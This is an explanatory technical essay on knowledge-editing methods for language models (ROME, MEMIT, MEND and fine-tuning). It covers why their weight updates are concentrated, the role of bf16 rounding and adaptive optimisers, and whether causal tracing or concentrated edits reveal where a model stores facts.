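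Rounding also lowered the robot models' performance, though it did not do so for the models of Shenfeld and colleagues. The 32-bit copy raised one model's success rate from 89.0% to 97.7%. At a tenth of the learning rate, it raised the success rate from 5.1% to 80.9%, though both versions were undertrained. So the changes lost to rounding sometimes matter. A higher learning rate can partly compensate, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training directly in bf16 requires one for this reason.

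### Is rounding the whole explanation?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that rounding is not the whole explanation. They first counted the changes again with a test suited to bf16, since a fixed threshold of 0.00001 is too strict for some weights and too lenient for others. Supervised fine-tuning still left far fewer weights unchanged (0.6% to 18.8%) than reinforcement learning did (36% to 92%). A higher learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear, as the rounding explanation predicts. But their training software already kept optimiser states and accumulated gradients in 32 bits, so they think something else must steer the visible changes towards certain weights.

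Their main evidence comes from five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's counterpart of W₂, for each pair of runs, an average of 58.5% of the weights changed by at least one run were changed by both, compared with 45.3% if each run's changed weights had been chosen at random. The changes formed stripes along the rows or columns of some attention matrices, so stripes in a heatmap can appear even when no one has tried to edit a particular fact.

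The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the random baseline gives every weight the same chance of changing. Rounding makes small weights much easier to change than large ones, and all five runs began with the same small weights, so some overlap would appear even if the 32-bit updates were not concentrated in any particular location. Zhu and colleagues also rotated the weight matrices without changing what the model computes, and the overlap disappeared. They attribute this to the geometry of the trained model, but the rotation also changed which weights were small, which could explain the result.

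A simpler reason to expect sparser updates from reinforcement learning is that its learning rates are usually lower. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, training became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. Reinforcement learning gradients also seem to vary more in direction from step to step. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones and found a cosine similarity of 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. If successive gradients are unrelated, a weight moves back and forth and is typically only about 20 step lengths from its starting point after 400 steps. A weight that moves steadily in one direction would be 400 step lengths away, far enough for the change to remain after rounding.

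The ROME paper's fine-tuning baseline, FT, uses a learning rate of 0.0005, more than 150 times the typical rate for reinforcement learning. Even in bf16, one step of that size would change any weight smaller than 0.25, which covers almost all of them. But FT+L limits the change to each GPT-J weight to 0.00005. In bf16, rounding would erase a change that small for weights above about 0.016, so FT+L would appear to change far fewer weights.

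### What happens without an adaptive optimiser?

The best test of the optimiser's role in real models is *Do We Need Adam?*, in which Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics by reinforcement learning with four optimisers. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, uses both an adaptive learning rate and a running average of the gradient. RMSProp uses only the adaptive learning rate, SGD with momentum uses only the running average, and plain SGD uses neither. The rank column gives the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the update's squared size, as a share of the maximum.

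| Optimiser | Adaptive learning rate | Weights changed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | 8.7% | 88% |
| RMSProp | yes | 13.5% | 85% |
| SGD with momentum | no | 0.01% | 26% |
| SGD | no | 0.01% | 26% |

The two adaptive optimisers changed about a thousand times as many weights as the other two, and momentum made little difference. This matches the small example above. Mukherjee and colleagues think that the adaptive learning rate enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise remove. SGD's changes were not confined to particular layers. Its average score on the mathematics tests was about the same as AdamW's (70.0 against 69.5 when the models could write longer answers).

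The 0.01% figure depends on the threshold. These models were in bf16, and a weight counted as changed only if it moved by more than 0.00001. SGD may have changed many others by less than that. The table's results also come from reinforcement learning on thousands of problems, where Adam's advantages seem to matter less than in supervised training.

Researchers have long considered SGD a poor choice for supervised training of language models. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) finds that this depends largely on the batch size, the number of examples that contribute to each step. SGD performs badly with large batches and comes closer to Adam with small ones. Editing a single fact uses the smallest possible batch, so SGD might be a practical way to fine-tune the model on that fact, and the update would then keep the concentration of the keys.

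## Why are the updates of ROME, MEMIT and MEND concentrated?

Part of the pattern in the editors' heatmaps comes from the editors' design and would appear whatever fact was edited. ROME adds one outer product to one matrix, so the heatmap of every other layer would be blank for any fact. Where the change falls within that matrix depends on the model, because it follows from the subject's key and the keys that ordinary text produces. MEMIT uses nearly the same formula. A trained network produces MEND's updates, but nothing in its training rewards sparse ones.

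### How ROME finds the key and the value

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, ROME's locating step, to pick one layer in each model, and then edited that layer for every fact. They picked layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 in GPT-J.

ROME then needs a key, k, for the subject. The key at the last token of "Pierre Curie" varies with the text before the name, so ROME runs the model on 20 short random texts that end in the name and averages the keys. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. This score is the harmonic mean of edit success, paraphrase generalisation and locality.

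To find the value, v, ROME replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector by gradient descent. The loss has two terms:

−log P("medicine" after "Pierre Curie's area of work is") + λ · KL(predictions after "Pierre Curie is a")

The KL term compares the predictions with those of the unedited model, so that the model still predicts that Curie is a person rather than, for example, a hospital. No weights change during this step.

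Adam is the optimiser here, as in the fine-tuning baselines, but it adjusts only the 1,600 numbers in v instead of 10.24 million weights. Adam tends to move all the numbers it adjusts by a similar amount, so here it can even out the rows of the update but can't spread it over more columns. This would help to explain why the dark columns are full from top to bottom.

### The least-squares problem

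The last step is to fit this pair into W₂ while disturbing other keys as little as possible. Let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text, and let r = v − W₂k be the residual. The problem is then to

minimise ‖ΔW K‖² subject to ΔW k = r

The quantity ‖ΔW K‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the outputs for all keys in K. It depends on K only through C = KKᵀ, the second-moment matrix of the keys. The diagonal entries of C show how large each number in a key tends to be, and the other entries show which numbers tend to be large together.

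A constrained minimum like this one has a standard solution. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each row of the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔW C = Λkᵀ

Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ gives ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Since ΔWk must equal r, Λ has to be r divided by the number kᵀC⁻¹k. The update is therefore

ΔW = (v − W₂k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Meng and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming that training had already made W₂ the best possible linear memory for its keys and values. The derivation above uses Gupta and colleagues' objective and doesn't require that assumption. The formula maps k to v whether or not W₂ works as a memory.

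In practice, C has to be estimated from a sample of keys. Meng and colleagues report using 100,000 keys from Wikipedia articles, taken from all kinds of tokens, not just names. C is invertible only if the sample contains as many linearly independent keys as there are numbers in each key, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) reports that MEMIT uses a far larger sample of 44 million tokens, which takes about eight hours per layer to process for Llama-2-7B.

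### Which columns change?

Every row of ROME's update is a multiple of the same vector, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this structure by comparing the update with candidate keys.

The rows differ only in scale, so each column's share of the update depends only on C⁻¹k and not on the new answer. An edit to Pierre Curie's birthplace would change the same columns in the same proportions as an edit to his area of work, because both use the same key. ROME's dark columns are therefore determined by the name "Pierre Curie", not by the fact that he was a physicist.

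If C were diagonal, the j-th entry of C⁻¹k would be the j-th number in the key divided by the mean square of that number in ordinary text. A number that is usually 0.05 has a mean square of 0.0025, and dividing by 0.0025 is the same as multiplying by 400. The largest changes can therefore fall in columns that are hardly active for most text, or even for the subject itself.

The real C is not diagonal, so each entry of C⁻¹k also depends on the other numbers in the key. Even if some numbers in k are zero, the matching entries of C⁻¹k usually aren't. ROME's update can therefore be concentrated, but it rarely has many entries that are exactly zero.

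### What happens to other keys?

Suppose another text produces the key k′. The edit changes its output by

ΔWk′ = (v − W₂k) · (kᵀC⁻¹k′)/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first factor is the residual, which is the same for every text. The second is a number called the disturbance coefficient. It is 1 for the edited key, which receives the whole residual, and 0 for a key the edit does not affect. It can also be negative or larger than 1.

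The example from the discussion of Adam, with the key k = (2, 0.1, −0.05, 0), shows how much C matters. The numbers are illustrative, not measured from a model. The table compares the update when C is the identity matrix, which ignores the statistics of the keys, with the update for a diagonal C. The values on this C's diagonal mean that the four numbers in a key typically have sizes of 2, 0.1, 0.05 and 1.

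| | C = identity | C = diag(4, 0.01, 0.0025, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| C⁻¹k | (2, 0.1, −0.05, 0) | (0.5, 10, −20, 0) |
| Share of squared update in column one | 99.7% | 0.05% |
| Norm of ΔW, as a multiple of the residual's norm | 0.50 | 7.46 |
| Coefficient for the key (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.997 | 0.333 |
| Coefficient for the key (0, 0, −1, 0) | 0.012 | 6.67 |

If C is the identity matrix, the column shares are the same as in plain gradient descent, and the update is the smallest that maps k to v. But it also adds nearly the whole residual to the output for (2, 0, 0, 0), a very common kind of key. With the diagonal C, column three holds 80% of the squared update and column two holds nearly all the rest. The update's norm is about 15 times larger, but it adds only a third of the residual to the output for the common key.

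The key (0, 0, −1, 0), however, receives 6.7 times the residual, compared with 0.012 times under the identity matrix. Its third number is 20 times the typical size, so keys like it are rare and contribute little to the average that ROME minimises.

Concentration is therefore different from locality. The update that is almost entirely in one column disturbs the common key most. The larger, less concentrated update disturbs the common key less but affects the rare key far more.

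### How large are the disturbances in real models?

If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, the formula gives an update whose mean squared coefficient, a measure of the average disturbance, is exactly 1/(kᵀC⁻¹k). No other update that maps k to v has a lower one. In the example it is 1/3, compared with 0.99 for the update that uses the identity matrix. In a real model, the average of kᵀC⁻¹k over all keys equals the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. For a subject with that value, the typical coefficient would be √(1/6,400) = 1/80, or 0.0125.

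ROME should therefore disturb the average Wikipedia token very little. We can be less sure of this for text that is rare in the Wikipedia sample or missing from it, such as computer code or other languages. *PropMEND* (2025), which uses MEMIT as a baseline, recomputed C on its own training data because the Wikipedia sample might not match that data.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured the coefficient between 128 CounterFact subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some larger ones. The values were closer to zero in larger models, which would follow partly from the average above, because larger models have longer keys.

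Some pairs of subjects had very high coefficients. In layer 0 of GPT-J, the coefficient was 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", and also for the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge, so that editing Mayakovsky's native language in this layer would also change Bukovsky's.

The spelling of the names is a simpler explanation. GPT-J's MLPs run in parallel with attention, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the current token. The names of both operating systems end in the token "1", so their keys in this layer are identical whatever the model has learned about them. The two surnames probably share their last token too. ROME edits layer 5 of GPT-J, where attention has already added information about the rest of the name, so we can infer little about its edits from these values.

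A low coefficient is undesirable when k′ comes from a paraphrase or translation of the edited statement, because the edit should reach it. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) measured the coefficient between English and other-language versions of the same facts in Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German, but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu.

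The coefficient alone doesn't predict whether an edit will transfer, though. After ROME edits in English, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 76% of the English tests on ZsRE, 83% of the German ones and 61% of the Urdu ones. This score also counts cases where the new answer was already more probable before the edit. The residual that would produce the right answer in another language points in a largely different direction, and Verma and colleagues consider this difference the main obstacle to transfer.

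Even within one language, the subject's key can differ between the edit and a later question. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) suggests that this is why ROME edits in higher layers generalise poorly.

### MEMIT

MEMIT has to store many facts at once, so it replaces ROME's strict constraint with a second squared error. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of R their residuals. With C now standing for the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, MEMIT minimises the disturbance to old keys, weighted by λ, plus the error on the new ones. The solution is

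ΔW = R K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

For a single fact, this simplifies to

ΔW = (v − W₂k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

The only difference from ROME is the λ in the denominator. It makes the update smaller, so the new output falls somewhat short of v, but the column pattern is the same.

Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J. Each key has 16,384 numbers, which is also the average of kᵀC⁻¹k, so a single-layer edit would write 52% of the residual for an average key. The share is probably higher for names, whose keys are rarer than those of ordinary words. Raising λ improved locality and fluency but lowered edit success and paraphrase generalisation, and the overall score was highest at around 10,000. Gupta and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT on single facts, with each method editing only one layer. Both scored 92.3 overall on GPT-J, and their scores differed by less than one point on GPT-2 XL and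 Llama-2-7B.

### Why the rank grows

With several facts, MEMIT's update is a sum of outer products, one for each fact:

ΔW = r₁q₁ᵀ + r₂q₂ᵀ + … + rₙqₙᵀ

Here rᵢ is the residual of fact i, and qᵢ is its key multiplied by (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. Each new subject can add a direction, so the rank can rise to n. GPT-J's W₂ has 4,096 rows, so an edit with 10,000 facts can reach full rank. Each subject also has its own column pattern, so the update will become less concentrated unless the subjects share their strongest columns.

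Gupta and colleagues also derived EMMET, a batch version of ROME that keeps the strict constraint for every fact. The rank of its update can grow in the same way. So ROME's update has rank one because ROME edits one fact at a time.

Further facts about the same subject don't raise the limit on the rank, because they share a key. W₂ can return only one output for each key, so if one edit changes Pierre Curie's area of work and another his birthplace, MEMIT produces a compromise between the two values. The variant MEMIT-Merge avoids this by optimising a single value for all the facts about a subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with several facts per subject and test questions phrased as instructions. Edit success was 50.5% for MEMIT and 75.5% for MEMIT-Merge.

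### Does MEMIT need C?

Liu and colleagues argue that C can do more harm than good. The keys for a statement and a question about the same fact were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, but C⁻¹ greatly enlarges any differences between them in directions that are rare in ordinary text. This is the same problem as with the rare key, but here it affects the subject of the edit.

When the wording changed, the update's effect on the output shifted by an average of 26.1 with C and 17.4 with the identity matrix in its place. The complete method, which uses the identity matrix and also finds the values differently, scored 63.3% on locality, compared with 63.8% for MEMIT-Merge and 64.3% for the unedited model.

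The difference between 26.1 and 17.4 could come from the shape of C, its scale, or both. In MEMIT's formula, unlike ROME's, the scale determines how much of the residual the edit writes, and a weaker edit would also cause a smaller shift.

Whether an editor can do without C depends on how similar the keys of different subjects are before C adjusts them. Liu and colleagues found them almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 in one comparison, so an edit to one subject would hardly affect another even without C. But in the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues found that the keys tended to be perpendicular only after adjustment with C. Replacing C with the identity matrix may therefore be safe in the layers that MEMIT usually edits and risky near the end of the model.

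### Spreading an edit over several layers

Each MLP adds its output to the token's vector, so several MLPs can each make part of one edit. For GPT-J, MEMIT first finds a vector for the subject's last token after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Layers 3 to 8 must together produce the difference between this vector and the current one.

MEMIT first assigns layer 3 a sixth of the difference. Changing layer 3 alters the keys in all the later layers, so MEMIT then runs the model again and measures how much of the difference remains. Layer 4 gets a fifth of the remainder, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 gets whatever is left. If every layer produced exactly its share, each would contribute a sixth of the total. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same procedure for models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from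 left to right.

Meng and colleagues spread the edit across six layers because earlier work had suggested that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. Spreading makes the edit smaller but also less concentrated. If the keys and their statistics were similar in all six layers, each update would be a sixth as large as a single-layer update, and the six together would have 41% of the single-layer update's norm.

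In their tests on GPT-J, editing more of these layers improved edit success, paraphrase generalisation and locality, while editing late layers worked considerably worse. Gupta and colleagues found that single-layer MEMIT could handle batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, and that spreading the edit across several layers helped with larger batches. In Llama-2-7B, single-layer edits worked for up to 256 facts, and spreading larger batches across layers didn't help.

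### MEND

MEND starts from the fine-tuning gradient, which for each token is the outer product of an error vector δ and a key k. Mitchell and colleagues apply an edit in four steps:

1. Run the model on the edit and store the key for every token in each editable matrix.
2. Backpropagate the loss to get the matching error vectors.
3. Pass each pair (k, δ) through a small trained network, which returns a new pair (k̃, δ̃).
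4. Subtract the sum of the new outer products from the weights:

ΔW = −α(δ̃₁k̃₁ᵀ + δ̃₂k̃₂ᵀ + …)

MEND learns the step size α separately for each matrix. In GPT models, it edits both MLP matrices in each of the last three layers, six matrices in all. For W₁, the "key" is the MLP's input, x. The rank of an update depends on the length of the edit and can reach 10 or even 100.

The small network initially returns its input unchanged, so an untrained MEND's update is close to a plain gradient step, except that MEND first standardises each number in k and δ by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the numbers in the example key average zero and have the typical sizes given above, standardising turns (2, 0.1, −0.05, 0) into (1, 1, −1, 0). Three columns would then each hold a third of the untrained update's squared size, as in Adam's first step. Any further concentration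 has to come from training, or from keys that have a few unusually large numbers even after standardising.

In each training step, MEND edits the model, tests the edited model on a paraphrase and on an unrelated input, and adjusts the small network to lower

L = 0.1 · L_edit + L_loc

L_edit is the negative log-probability of the new answer after the paraphrase. L_loc is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on the unrelated input. Neither term measures the update's size or how many of its columns or entries are zero. Two updates with the same effect on the predictions have the same loss, even if one changes five columns and the other changes all of them.

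L_loc may still favour some columns indirectly, because it penalises changes that affect many unrelated inputs. It would then have a similar effect to C in ROME, but it measures changes in the model's final predictions instead of one matrix's outputs.

One test on distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, suggests that what MEND learns about the columns is useful. MEND transforms the vectors k and δ into k̃, which determines the columns, and δ̃, which determines the rows. When it transformed both, edit success was 86% and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.225. When it transformed only δ, success was 80% and perplexity rose by 0.445. When it transformed only k, success was 63% and perplexity rose by 0.559. On BART base, these variants differed very little.

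MEND makes several edits at once by adding up their separate updates, whereas MEMIT solves for all the facts together. On BART base, MEND's success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125. *PropMEND*, a more recent hypernetwork editor, keeps MEND's network structure.

### What each method fixes in advance

The table compares the three editors with FT on one layer, using the settings for GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0. The last two columns describe a single edited matrix before rounding.

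| Method | Fixed by design | Computed or learned | Layers | Maximum rank | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT on one layer | Layer, optimiser | Every weight in W₂, by gradient descent | 21 | Number of tokens with SGD, higher with Adam | Where the gradient is always zero |
| ROME | Layer, rank, formula | Key and value for each fact; C from sample text | 5 | 1 | None, except by coincidence |
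| MEMIT | Layers, formula, λ | Keys and target vector for each fact; C from sample text | 3 to 8 | Number of different subjects | None, except by coincidence |
| MEND | Layers, form of the update | Small networks, trained on many example edits | 25 to 27 | Number of tokens in the edit | None, except by coincidence |

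## Does a concentrated update show that a fact is stored in one place?

No. An editor can make a concentrated change in many different layers and get the new answer each time, so the position of the change doesn't reveal where the model kept the old answer. The sparsity hypothesis still has an appealing argument behind it:

1. A model stores each fact in a small number of weights.
2. A precise edit therefore needs to change only those weights.
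3. So if an edit works and its update is concentrated, the changed weights are the ones that stored the fact.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the model did store each fact in a few weights. Changing those weights may be one way to edit the fact, but a concentrated change elsewhere might work just as well. Whether models store facts so compactly is a separate question, and the best-known evidence that they do comes from causal tracing.

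### What causal tracing measures

Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

- In the clean run, the prompt is unaltered, and they record every internal state.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which usually makes the answer wrong.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean state, at one token and one layer.

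The indirect effect of that state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 points, at the last token of the subject in layer 15. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues held the MLPs at their corrupted values, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring those in higher layers mostly still did. This suggests that the MLPs in between contribute to recalling the fact.

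This is good evidence that middle-layer MLPs matter when the model processes a subject's name, but it doesn't narrow the location down to "a small number of weights". The 6.6 points come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, and their W₂ matrices hold about 100 million weights. Tracing also changes activations rather than weights, so it shows where information passes through the model. Meng and colleagues thought that several middle layers each add part of the information, and conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

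They then tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and paraphrase generalisation peaked at layer 18, close to the layers with the largest tracing effects. But both results are averages over many facts, so they don't show that a fact with its strongest tracing effect in layer 10 is easiest to edit in layer 10.

### Do learned editors provide better evidence?

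ROME's concentrated updates aren't evidence that a fact is stored in one place, because ROME's formula makes them concentrated regardless of where the model stored the fact. The updates of KnowledgeEditor and MEND are stronger evidence, since nothing in their training rewarded concentration, although KnowledgeEditor's design may also contribute to it.

However, ROME and MEND successfully edited the same facts in different layers of Llama 2. If a successful concentrated update showed where a fact was stored, those facts would have to be stored in both places. A learned editor more likely finds a place where changing the weights affects the answer a lot and unrelated predictions little.

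### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, and tracing finds that place, then tracing should predict which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J answered correctly and used ROME to edit each fact in each of nine layers. For each layer, they also measured the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered when it restored five neighbouring layers at a time.

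The tracing peaks were widely scattered, with many in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. (Hase and colleagues count layers from 1, so ROME's usual layer 5 is their layer 6.) Yet ROME worked in almost every layer tested. Its rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, averaged 99% in layer 6 and more than 96% in every other tested layer except the last. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative in layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most layers.

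They then used regression to estimate how much of the variation in edit scores could be explained by the choice of layer and the tracing effect. They measured locality with the neighbourhood score shown in the table.

| Edits | Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Rewrite | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| ROME, 74 facts with concentrated tracing effects | Rewrite | 92.7% | 2.0% | 92.9% |
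| ROME | Paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| ROME | Neighbourhood | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Fact forcing, fine-tuning five layers | Rewrite | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% in every layer but the last. Most of the variation must therefore be between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. The paraphrase score is a fairer test because it varies for many other reasons, but tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points.

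If most facts are spread over many layers, any edit will hit part of the fact, and tracing can't help choose where to edit. To check whether this explained their result, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The result was nearly the same (second row of the table).

They also tried to reconcile tracing and editing by changing what the edit had to do:

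- Tracing reversal trains the model to give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer.
- Fact amplification raises the probability of the true answer.
- Fact forcing trains the model to give the true answer even when the subject is noisy, as in tracing itself.

They ran these with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change, applied to one layer or five. Across all combinations, tracing added at most 3.2 points to what the choice of layer explained. The largest gain was for fact forcing, which few people would want to do in practice. Results were similar on GPT-2 XL, on the ZsRE dataset, and when they set states to zero instead of adding noise.

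### Is one layer good enough for every fact?

More recent work suggests that the best layer depends mostly on the model. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact in every layer, then compared the fact's best layer with the single layer that was best on average. With a variant of ROME on Llama-2-7B, edit success on ZsRE was 96.9% with each fact's best layer and 96.7% with the fixed one. The gap was larger for Wikipedia-style biographies on Gemma3-12B, where success was 93.0% and 85.4%. These gaps overstate the benefit of choosing a layer for each fact, because the researchers picked the best layers after seeing the results.

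If each fact could be edited only where the model stored it, and those places were as scattered as the tracing peaks in GPT-J, editing a single layer should work much worse than this.

Tracing can still help to choose that single layer. Datta and colleagues found that layers chosen by tracing worked better than random ones. Their method, which picks the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers are most alike, did slightly better than tracing. On GPT-2 XL, its overall score was 1.9% higher on average.

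Other recent comparisons, which also average over many facts, give mixed results:

- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that tracing effects and edit success rose and fell together across the layers of one model, LLaDA, with a correlation of 0.98. In another model, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already declined.
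- *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits.
- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested a learned editor on Gemma3. Edit success was 94.8% in the last three layers and 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing.

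### Does tracing find the fact or the subject?

The study that introduced KnowEdit tested whether tracing can distinguish facts by measuring how much the layers it picked out overlapped for related facts and for unrelated ones. A score of 0 means no more overlap than facts in general have, and 1 means complete overlap. With more than five layers included, the score stayed below 0.6 for both kinds, and the researchers concluded that tracing hardly distinguished them. This is weak evidence by itself, because a score just under 0.6 isn't especially low.

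In a clearer example, the researchers traced the fact that the band SMAP was formed in Japan, a related question about that country's language, and an unrelated fact about what type of group SMAP was. All three led to roughly the same place, around layer 5. The researchers suggest that tracing finds the area related to the entity rather than the whole fact.

The way GPT-style models process text makes this likely. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so if a prompt starts with "SMAP", the model's states at that name are the same whatever follows. Any difference between two traces at that point must come from how later tokens use those states. ROME's column pattern likewise reflects the subject rather than the fact.

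The wording of the prompt can also move the peak. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the Eiffel Tower's location gave a peak at layer 16 for one prompt, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. These are only a few examples, and the third prompt ("The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in") has several reasonable continuations besides "Paris". But if the peak marked a storage site, it shouldn't move when only the wording changes.

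*Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose which layers to edit, and found that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. It seems unlikely that instruction tuning moved the facts themselves. A change in how the model processes the prompts would be a simpler explanation.

### Writing a fact where the model doesn't normally read it

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some of them do. The structure of a transformer makes this plausible. Leaving out attention, the vector for a token after the last layer is

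h = x + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_L

where x is the token's initial vector and vᵢ is the output of the MLP in layer i. If adding a vector r to h would change the answer, an edit can add r to any of the vᵢ. It can override what several other layers contribute without changing any of them. In a real model, the later layers also process r, so the same r won't work everywhere, but ROME computes a new value for each layer it edits.

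Hase and colleagues found this surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. They cite a 2021 study of BERT as evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains this in more detail. In GPT-2 XL, W₂ converts 6,400 numbers to 1,600, so at least 4,800 independent directions in the key have no effect on W₂'s output. Those directions may still carry information about the subject, and an intervention can use that information.

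The researchers took pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They looked for a single direction in the key where copying the second prompt's component into the first would change the answer from Paris to Rome. They found directions that worked, yet copying the whole key had almost no effect. Each direction combines a part that differs between the two subjects, which W₂ ignores, with a part that affects the output but normally varies little. Copying along this direction makes the second part vary with the subject too.

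On a simpler task, where the model chooses between two names, copying along such a direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Copying only the part that W₂ uses removed 13.5%, and copying the whole key made the preference 8% stronger. So a small, well-chosen change to an MLP can strongly affect an answer that the MLP normally does little to produce.

In a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction. The researchers therefore expect rank-one edits to work in most MLPs between two parts of the model that exchange the relevant information, whether or not those MLPs recall the fact.

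Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness. An earlier method had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as encoding truthfulness. Its simple edits worked much better on these heads than on random ones, which looked like strong evidence that the heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen one. For 5 of 24 randomly selected heads, editing that head alone did about as well as training the weights in every head. Truthfulness is not a single fact, and these edits changed attention rather than MLPs, but the result shows that a location can look special just because the editing method is too weak to succeed elsewhere.

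If a model can be edited in many places, a small edit can succeed whether the original fact is stored in a few weights or in millions. Part of the sparsity hypothesis still holds, because a concentrated update is often enough to change an answer. But the success of such an update doesn't show where the fact is stored.

### Does a fact have one place at all?

The knowledge-neuron thesis makes the strongest claim about storage, which is that typically two to five neurons hold a fact. A neuron here is one entry of the key, together with the column of W₂ that it multiplies. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these", and by their measures grammar was about as localised as facts. Suppressing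 these neurons changed the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Finding a few influential neurons therefore does not show that they store a fact, or even that they determine the answer.

Niu and colleagues also question whether ROME edits a fact in the ordinary sense. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when the sentence began with "Ottawa", it still wrote that Ottawa was the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the two directions of a statement need separate edits. What we call one fact may be several associations in the model, which need not all be stored in the same place.

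Other work questions whether the neuron is the right unit. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) notes that several neurons can redundantly encode the same fact. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for studying features, which correspond to patterns of activity across neurons. A fact could be represented by a few features and still involve many columns of W₂.

The type of layer may differ between models too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the familiar peak in early MLPs, but Qwen models peaked in early attention layers. The paper's tests did not fully agree. Replacing Qwen's attention outputs with corrupted ones barely reduced the effect, while blocking those outputs completely did point to attention. MEMIT-Merge changes only MLPs, yet most of its edits to a Qwen2.5 model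 succeeded, which is hard to explain if edits work only where recall takes place.

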